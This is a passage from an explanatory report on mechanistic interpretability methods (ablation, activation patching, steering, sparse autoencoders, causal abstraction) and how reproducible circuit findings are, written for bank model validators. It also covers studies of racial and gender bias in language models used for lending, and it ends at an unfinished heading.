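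The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Analysts run the network on an image, overwrite the component's activation before the next layer uses it, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They can replace the activation with zero, with its average over many images, or with its value on another image. The choice matters because zero is an extreme value, not a neutral one, for a component whose activation is normally around 5.

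Activation patching takes two inputs and three runs. The analysts first run the network on a portable image, which gets a raw urgency score of 3. They then process the same image to give it the texture of a fixed machine, and the score falls to −1. Researchers call the first input "clean" and the second "corrupted". In the third run, the analysts use the corrupted image again but copy in the layer 5 components' activations from the clean run. If the score is now 2, the share of the effect restored is

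(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

For this image, restoring these components alone brings back three quarters of the texture's effect. The shares for different components don't have to add up to 100%, because components can duplicate or depend on each other.

The result also depends on the scale. Converting the three raw scores to probabilities with the sigmoid function gives about 95%, 27% and 88%, which raises the share restored to about 90%. The analysts should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Lan and colleagues also recommend using several kinds of corrupted input, since the choice can change the outcome.

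Steering adds a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. The direction might be the average activation for portable images minus the average for fixed ones. If the urgency score rises with α, the direction can influence the output. This doesn't show that the network normally relies on that direction, especially if the effect only appears when α is very large.

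An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction about how a model's output will change. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that adds 17 and 25. A person would carry a 1 to the tens column for this sum, but not for 30 plus 47. If some part of the network stores the carried digit, copying that part's activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

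### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behavior. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behavior back. The two tests can disagree, as they would for component A in these two networks:

| How the network uses components A and B | Ablate A only | Restore A only | Component A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one raises the score | Score stays high | Score rises | Sufficient but not necessary |
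| Only both together raise the score | Score falls | Score stays low | Necessary but not sufficient |

An analyst who used only ablation would miss A in the first network, and one who only restored activations would miss it in the second. A vendor that claims to have found the single component behind a decision should report the results of both tests.

If the bank's developers try to fix the model by ablating a component that responds to gambling payments, another component may still pass on the same information. The validator can easily check this by adding gambling payments to some customers' records and seeing whether the edited model's scores change.

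### How analysts find and test a circuit

Finding a circuit by patching every connection in the network separately takes one run per connection, which quickly becomes impractical. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed very slightly. The estimates are rough, so a slower version averages the gradients over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs. Analysts then keep the connections with the largest estimated effects as the proposed circuit.

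Next, they test whether the circuit can produce the behavior without the rest of the network. They replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted input and calculate faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the full network's score, m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the score with everything replaced. If these are 3, 2.6 and −1, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 90%.

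The full network is always 100% faithful to itself, so a circuit must also be small to be informative. Lan and colleagues describe a further check called minimality, in which analysts remove each component from the circuit in turn and confirm that the circuit matches the full network less closely each time.

A validator should also ask for results on individual cases. A circuit that reproduced 150% of the effect for half the customers and 30% for the other half would average 90% without describing any customer's score well.

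### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Analysts can also build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In a common design, the autoencoder computes the features f from an activation h, then uses them to build a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)
ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

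The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. An activation of 768 numbers might become 20,000 features, with only 50 active for a given input.

An analyst can then switch off a feature and see how the output changes. But the reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing h with ĥ may change the output before the analyst has edited anything. To avoid this, the analyst can subtract only the chosen feature's contribution from h and leave the reconstruction error in place. The analyst still cannot test what is in that error by editing features. If the autoencoder never learned a feature for image texture, these edits will not expose the portable-machine shortcut.

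An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In an artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations while missing most of the known features. On real activations, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activity they had fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.73 on causal editing and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. A vendor that shows an edit working as predicted should therefore also show that random features do worse.

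Attribution graphs connect features into a diagram of how a language model produced a particular output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds the graph from a "replacement model", which substitutes a more interpretable network for some of the original's components. It also holds the attention patterns fixed. These determine which earlier words the model draws on, so the graph cannot explain why the model drew on one passage and ignored another. The largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts.

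Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. A graph is best used as a source of hypotheses. If a graph suggested that the drafting model left out a lawsuit because the model treated the case as settled, an analyst would still need to test this with interventions on the original model.

### What causal abstraction claims

A validator would find a short algorithm much easier to review than a circuit with hundreds of connections. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm correctly describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

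The theory requires a mapping between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. If the algorithm is a correct abstraction, changing a variable must have the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. For the transaction model, the algorithm might count the days since the last salary payment, check whether the balance is below $500, and raise the predicted risk if the gap is long and the balance is low. If interchange interventions confirmed each step, a validator could review the algorithm for conceptual soundness, much as they would review the coefficients of a regression.

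The matching part of the network usually spans more than one neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in a layer's activations to swap by adjusting them until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's predictions.

### What the benchmark found

Researchers used to test each new method on their own examples with their own measures. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks, which include arithmetic, multiple-choice science questions and completing a sentence with the right name. They used four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

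One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits by measuring how far faithfulness is from 100% across many circuit sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02 or 0.03. On the harder science questions, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best method 0.18. Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall. Patching each connection exactly sometimes did worse than estimating the effects, perhaps because exact patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also measures one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

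The other part tests whether methods can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm. The table shows average interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1, the largest model, across the layers tested.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a science question | 88% | 85% | 74% |
| The answer's position in the list of choices | 74% | 69% | 55% |
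| The country a city is in | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| The carried digit in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% |

DAS did best, though it had an advantage as the only method that used the proposed algorithm to construct its features. The sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. No method found convincing evidence of the carried digit, and the results for another model, Gemma 2, were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't detect. This matters to a validator because a vendor could propose a sensible algorithm for a credit model that the network doesn't use.

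In nearly all of these tests, the researchers excluded questions the model had answered wrongly. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but validators are particularly interested in a model's mistakes.

Methods have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. Non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables.

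### Activations that the network never produces

Activation patching can combine values from real inputs in unrealistic ways. For example, the result could represent a 19-year-old customer who has made 30 years of mortgage payments. This weakens the argument by supporters of patching that it is more realistic than setting activations to zero because every copied value comes from a real input.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric example to show how an intervention can produce activations outside a network's natural distribution. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. If an analyst combines the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the center. The paper shows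 that something similar can happen with almost any shape. When the researchers tested three common methods on real networks, including sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS, all three produced activations outside the natural distribution.

An intervention can create an unusual activation. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers ignore how it differs from natural ones. But it might also trigger a pathway that the network never normally uses. The output could then change as the analyst predicted, but for a different reason. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by training the intervention to produce activations close to natural ones, which they present as a first step.

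Analysts can at least check whether patched activations fall outside the normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, measures how far each patched activation is from that range. It flags those beyond a threshold and treats them as a concern if the patch also had a sizable effect. A bank using this method should set its threshold from the distances for ordinary customers, because an activation made up of hundreds of numbers can be far from the average even when it is normal.

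### Backup components

An ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that other parts of a language model compensated when researchers deleted a component involved in recalling facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behavior in several models and on ordinary text, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

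Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components were already counteracting the deleted one before the deletion. This is a simpler explanation than backups that switch on only afterward. Suppose one component raises a score by 1.0 and another responds by lowering it by 0.7. Deleting the first removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3.

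To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention instead of just deleting a component. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and gradually replaced the main components' activations with those from the opposite statement. If backups switched on only when needed, their response should have jumped at some point. Instead, it changed roughly linearly for 68 of 81 downstream directions, and 52 of those opposed the main components.

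The evidence is fairly strong for this task, since lines fitted at three intervention strengths also predicted the response at other strengths. But the researchers had chosen the directions because they were linked to words about truth, so the proportions may not apply to a whole network. The relationship was also linear only within the natural range of activations.

A validator who ablates the transaction model's gambling component and sees little change should therefore not conclude that the model does not use information about gambling. Trying several intervention strengths and ablating related components together would be better.

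### Subspace illusions

Interventions on a single direction, such as those DAS finds, carry another risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that simply copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries information to the output. The first activation varies but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

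Now suppose an analyst patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as expected. The patch produces this output by activating h₂, which the network never uses, while h₃ still holds the original 1. From the output alone, the analyst might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

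Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Patching one whole component of layer 8 slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, but patching a single direction within that component reduced the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, that passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

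Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also apply the check to h₃ in the copying network. Without the part that cannot affect the output, patching h₃ moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of to 5, so the check would reject the correct answer. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on others.

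Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components may share a function, so one could matter without changing the answer on its own. That seems right, but the reply shows that their check isn't conclusive by itself. A validator can also compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole component. If patching the component does nothing and patching one direction inside it has a large effect, the claim needs more evidence.

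### Can any algorithm fit any network?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem with causal abstraction. It proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for any given output each layer has some activation that can produce it, and that the network solves the task.

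Roughly, if every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and set an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The mapping then performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

The researchers also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights that could not do the name task. They trained non-linear mappings between these models and a simple algorithm for the task, and interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

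Causal abstraction can still be useful despite this result. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. A mapping they trained had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. Linear mappings, which most studies use, came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. But using only linear mappings assumes that the network stores information linearly, and it may not.

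The solution resembles the control tasks for probes. A vendor should fix the type of mapping in advance, test it on new kinds of input, and repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. The gains from non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task need the same scrutiny.

### What 300 cases can show

Even a sound intervention covers only the cases tested. Suppose validators suspect that a component makes the transaction model respond to merchant codes. They ablate the component for each of 300 randomly drawn customers and count a change of more than half a percentage point in the default probability as material. They find no material change for any of them.

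The component could still matter for some other customers. If it affected a share p of all customers, the chance of drawing 300 unaffected ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p = 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. When no case shows a material change, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same bound. If two of the 300 customers had shown a material change, the upper bound would have been about 2.1%.

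For a bank with a million customers, a bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 affected people. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the validators would need about 3,000 cases without a material change.

The bound applies only to the population the validators sampled. If they drew existing customers, it does not cover next year's applicants or a recession. The sample also gives little information about small groups. If 2% of customers are small businesses, it would contain about six, and finding no effect in those six only shows that the rate among small businesses is probably below 39%. If that group mattered, the validators could draw a separate sample of 300 small businesses.

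The bound also applies only to the intervention the validators ran, not to other components or to a stronger intervention on the same one. It can't rule out that another component offset the effect and hid it. The validators must choose the component and define a material change before they look at the sample. If they tried 50 components on the same 300 customers and reported the one that never produced a material change, the 1% figure would no longer be valid.

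## Would a second analyst reach the same finding?

Effective challenge assumes that competent people who examine the same model will reach compatible findings. If the bank's developers report that 5% of customers in a test sample defaulted, a validator with the same records should also get 5%. If the validator gets 8%, someone has made a mistake, and they can look for it. A circuit is harder to check this way because finding one involves choosing many settings, and a validator who makes different but equally reasonable choices may get a different circuit. The bank would then have two findings and no obvious mistake to explain the difference.

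*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that in other fields, independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data have regularly reached conflicting conclusions. In interpretability, Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performs a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper in 2025 showed that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. A bank that has to approve a model this quarter can't wait two years for researchers to resolve such a disagreement.

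### Measuring disagreement

In August 2026, Mahale measured how often defensible settings lead to conflicting statements about a model. The study used GPT-2 Small on the name task, in which the model reads that John and Mary go to the store and John buys flowers for someone, and should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including the circuit search algorithm, the ablation method, the metric and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published work, and Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main runs.

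A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under Annex IV of the EU AI Act. Each statement recorded which layers of the network (early, middle or late) were most responsible for the behavior and whether the circuit involved few or many components.

Mahale reports two main figures. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses, picked at random, produce different statements. The modal share is the proportion of analyses that produce the most common statement. Suppose ten analysts study the transaction model, and six conclude that late layers drive the score while four conclude that early layers do. There are 45 possible pairs of analysts, and 6 × 4 = 24 of those pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 24/45, or 53%. The modal share is 60%. For any number of statements, the flip rate is

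F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements.

Under Mahale's acceptance rule, a statement is fit to file only if its modal share (the share of analysts who give the most common answer) reaches a standard set in advance. The loosest standard considered was 80%, which would require at least eight of the ten analysts to agree, so their result would not meet it.

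GPT-2 did worse than this example. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behavior to many components in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. A reviewer who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

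Mahale also tested simpler statements, meant for a person affected by a decision, about the part of the input that mattered. Even when only two statements were possible, 39.5% of pairs disagreed and the modal share was 72.9%. This is worrying for a bank that hopes to use a circuit to explain why it refused a loan.

### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, so it is not surprising that their descriptions differed. Mahale therefore recalculated the flip rate in several ways.

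| Analyses compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Only analyses that used the same metric | 59.4% |
| All analyses, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Only circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last figure is the fairest measure of whether analysts disagree about where the behavior happens. It is much lower than the headline rate but still above the 20% limit that Mahale set in advance. It is also an average across circuits of very different sizes. More than a third of them had 5,000 connections or more, and those all produced the same statement. For smaller circuits, which are the ones a validator could read, the flip rate at each size was between 34% and 58% on a slightly more detailed version of the statement.

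Discovered circuits contain information about the model, but not enough to make analysts agree. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones had a flip rate of 27.5% and the random ones 42.3%. An initial comparison that didn't match circuits by size made the discovered ones seem less consistent than the random ones, which had a flip rate of 67.7%. That comparison was misleading because a large random circuit touches every component and can only produce one statement.

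There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to other models. Mahale discarded 52.3% of the analyses because no circuit met the required threshold. One of the four metrics lost almost none of its analyses, while the others lost between 63% and 78%, so that one metric now accounts for about half of those that remain. The study also covers only one small language model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper came out and does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026. The transaction model could be more or less consistent than GPT-2.

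### Why reasonable analyses disagree

Sometimes more than one circuit fits the evidence. Suppose two components of the transaction model both carry information about a gap in salary, and either can raise the score. A circuit through either component would then reproduce the model's behavior. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that no amount of this evidence can single out one explanation.

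*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of networks so small that researchers could check every possible explanation. The networks had learned simple logical functions. A single network had several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the tests of causal abstraction. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

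Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in language models using questions that take two steps, such as naming the villain in the main character's story. In 28 cases across three small models, patching 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the answer to the first step. In 17 of those cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause the change. An analyst who reported only one group as the neurons responsible would have given an incomplete explanation.

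Noise is another cause of differing findings, and researchers may be able to reduce it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like a poll result. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original examples and searched for a circuit using each one. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across the models and tasks they studied was 56%, which is the overlap between two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 (72/128). Changing the settings could reduce the overlap much further. In one case, two changes left an overlap of 8.6% with the reference circuit.

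Méloux and colleagues traced part of the problem to how much each connection's effect varies between inputs. In GPT-2, the exact effect typically varied by about half its average size. When fast methods were used to approximate the effect, the estimates varied by more than their average size. If an analyst keeps only the highest-scoring connections, small changes in the data will therefore move some connections above or below the cutoff.

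Analysts may also disagree because they are asking slightly different questions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known circuit for the name task. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness score of 87%, but other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100% or below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero removes all the information they carry, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one name from another.

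Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed them to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. An analyst who used only the first method could easily have labeled them "capital city neurons".

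### Do different circuits describe the same mechanism?

If they do, much of this disagreement may be harmless. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task where the models repeat a sequence of words, rare in some tests and common in others. The circuits for rare and common words differed, which might suggest that the models handle the two kinds of words differently.

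But the differences had little effect on what the circuits did. The researchers started with the connections that every group of circuits shared, then added those found for only one group of words. The additions improved performance on other words 81% to 97% as much as on the words they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests correctly detected the difference, so it is less likely that they missed one in the main experiment.

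Mahale tested whether this could explain the conflicting statements about GPT-2 by checking whether different circuits got the same sentences right. The circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but two circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% even if their errors were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits, so they were not interchangeable.

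Many of the circuits barely worked, which weakens this evidence against a shared mechanism. A third had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of sentences right, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the network uses. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, although they still tended to make different mistakes. By contrast, Makou and colleagues compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. They had rejected one of the fast search methods that Mahale relied on because, at matching circuit sizes, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy in their larger models.

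Mahale's study is therefore better evidence about what analysts might file than about how GPT-2 works. Validators still face a serious problem, because analysts use these methods and can cite published work to defend them.

Accurate circuits can also have few connections in common. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same model and task as Mahale and searched for circuits that overlapped as little as possible. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each got every sentence right but shared only 96 connections. It seems a stretch to call these one mechanism just because their answers match. In some cases the mechanisms probably do differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tested circuits on other versions of the task they came from, such as one with different wording.

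*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version explained the model's behavior on the others in fewer than half of the pairs it covers. Similarly, a circuit that the bank's analysts find using data on salaried customers may not describe how the model scores self-employed customers.

### What would make findings more repeatable

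Mahale proposes that a company declare every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The company would then run the combinations of settings and report the modal share, the flip rate and the proportion of analyses that failed. A regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct.

Because the company writes the list of settings, it could raise the modal share by leaving out those that give awkward answers. An independent validator should therefore be able to add to the list. The company could also make its statement vaguer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were consistent from one example to the next but not specific to a task, because different tasks used largely the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to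 a task but varied between examples. A vague statement might therefore pass the 80% standard but be of little use. Even a specific statement could pass and be wrong if all the methods missed the same thing.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that analysts report uncertainty by resampling their data at least 100 times and publishing the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This is simpler than running thousands of combinations, but resampling alone would not reveal disagreement caused by the settings, so they recommend varying the settings too. The 80% minimum may be too strict if circuits with different connections can do the same job, as Makou and colleagues found.

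Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method repeatedly deletes a random portion of the examples, searches for a circuit in what remains, and keeps only the components that appear consistently. Those components are then guaranteed, with high statistical confidence, to stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

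r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs in which a component must appear. If p is 90% and τ is 95%, r is 5. That would protect a finding against a few odd customers in the sample, but a second analyst would probably draw a whole new sample and might also use a different search method.

The auditing proposal from Lan and colleagues is less technical. They want researchers to share replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a common platform, and to develop the most useful lessons into minimal guidelines for auditors. As a precedent, they cite a biology standard that sets the minimum researchers must report about certain genetic experiments. They also suggest tracking the assumptions behind each claim, so that the claim would be flagged if one proved false. The platform doesn't have a community of users yet, and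 Lan and colleagues warn against treating any guidelines as a definitive checklist. But guidelines that experts had agreed on could supply a list of defensible settings that the company did not write itself, which Mahale's protocol lacks.

Repeating an analysis many times takes a lot of computing time. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours for their extractions, on models far smaller than the one a bank would use to draft credit memos. A bank's validators could use less by choosing their own settings before they see the developers' circuit, then comparing conclusions. If the two circuits look different, but interventions on both indicate that the transaction model rates a customer as riskier when salary payments stop, the validators could report that conclusion and the evidence for it, and leave out the claim about which layers are responsible.

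## What have studies of financial and medical models found?

Most research on probes and circuits uses simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Since 2024, a few teams have tried the same methods on tasks from lending, hiring and medicine. Almost all studied general-purpose language models, so their findings apply more directly to the drafting model than to the transaction model or the X-ray model.

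### Fair-lending complaints and financial news

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an early study from the US credit card company Discover, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) asked GPT-2 Small whether a lender had broken fair-lending law. In their prompts, a man with a credit score of 600 qualified for an $80,000 loan, while a woman with the same income and a score of 800 qualified for only $40,000. The model leaned toward "Yes", but it leaned toward "No" when the researchers replaced the woman with a second man. They then used activation patching to find which activations from the original prompts moved the answer back toward "Yes".

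GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Three heads in the last two layers pushed strongly toward "Yes", and two in nearby layers pushed the other way.

This is weak evidence that those heads recognize discrimination. The experiment used four prompts, and the two versions of each differed only in a name and some pronouns, so the heads might only detect that one of the borrowers is a woman. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed prompts in which a woman received a fair offer. One of the three helpful heads had also pushed toward "No" in another test, which used customer complaints and a different method. Both results could be correct, but a validator who called that head a "violation detector" would need to say which prompts and method the claim relies on.

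Golgoon and colleagues call their work a first step and used no customer data. They also proposed similar experiments on complaints about unfair or deceptive practices. They defined these complaints partly by keywords such as "misleading" and "cheated", so a bank could find them with a text search.

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to improve a model's answers as well as explain them. The two analysts, who work at Barclays but wrote in a personal capacity, asked a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to rate financial news on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They then steered a sparse autoencoder feature related to credit risk and compared the ratings with human labels. With steering, the model correctly rated 953 "very positive" statements, up from 654.

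This is a large improvement, but it may have little to do with credit risk. Steering reduced the number of "very positive" statements wrongly rated "somewhat positive" from 769 to 473, and the number of neutral statements given that rating from 132 to 36. So steering may just have made the model less likely to answer "somewhat positive", whatever the statement was about. Tatsat and Shater compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. Steering a random feature by the same amount would have been a useful check, especially since random features did as well as trained ones in the causal editing test by Korznikov and colleagues.

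Tatsat and Shater also built a system to flag biased language in loan files, and illustrated it with five invented sentences. It flagged three, including one that called a single mother with irregular income high-risk. Features related to bias accounted for 36% to 41% of the active features in the flagged sentences and 25% to 28% in the other two. Five sentences are far too few to estimate an error rate. The system responds to wording, so it would probably miss a loan officer who turned down single mothers but wrote "insufficient income".

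The third system was meant to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. It looked up financial documents before answering if two finance features made up less than 20% of the total feature activation. In the example, about the deadline for a US securities filing, the model's original answer of four business days agreed with the general rule in the documents, and the lookup added exceptions and a source. The finance features indicate whether a text is about finance, not whether it is true. If the drafting model invented a lawsuit, the memo would still be full of financial language, so the system could miss the error.

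### Race in simulated mortgage applications

Decisions about individual applicants allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change an applicant's race and keep everything else the same. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, did this with five language models that anyone can download, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. They simulated 197 applicants to resemble real mortgage borrowers and asked each model what interest rate to charge. In some tests they stated the applicant's race, and in others they instead named a university, Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black.

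The table shows how much more the models charged Black applicants than white applicants on average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A negative number means the models charged white applicants more.

| Model | Credit score and race only | Full financial profile and race | Full financial profile and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 13 | 32 | 16 |
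| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite a study of real mortgages that found a gap of 13.1 basis points, or 6.5 after allowing for differences such as credit scores. Adding financial details to the prompt narrowed the gap for some models, widened it for others, and reversed it for Command R. A bank that tested a model only with a short prompt could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how the model behaves in use.

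The researchers then steered the models' activations to counteract the influence of race. This reduced the gap by about a third on average and by up to 70%, without harming overall performance. The average loan in their sample was $285,000, so a gap of 15 basis points would cost a borrower about $430 in the first year. A one-third reduction would still leave a cost of about $285, which few compliance officers would accept.

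*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers and does not represent the Bank's views. They tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically White or typically Black. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in just 22 pairs, favoring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates runs from about −0.5 to +0.75 percentage points, so a validator who checked only the outputs would have found no problem.

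The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer and then almost disappeared in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers took 32 White-named applicants whom the model had approved and steered their activations toward the average for Black names. At the highest strength, steering in some of the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, approvals for Black-named applicants were the easiest to reverse.

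These results show that amplifying information connected to race can change a decision, but not that this information affects ordinary decisions. The average difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation, and the strongest steering multiplied it by 40, which is a far bigger change than a different name would cause.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so a control of equal size would have been more convincing. They also found that inserting information from a late layer into a middle one reversed every approval at a lower multiplier, but the late-layer difference was much larger, which may explain part of its effect.

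The researchers also used sparse autoencoders at four layers to look for a feature for race, and found none. They suggest that information about race may be spread across many features, or that an autoencoder with about 16,000 features was too small to isolate it. A vendor's report of finding no feature for race would therefore be poor evidence that a model contains no information about race.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough. The steering results alone would be weak support for this conclusion, but they also found that changing the model's instructions or training it a little further could undo its equal treatment. This finding is relevant to a bank that plans to customize the model.

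### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

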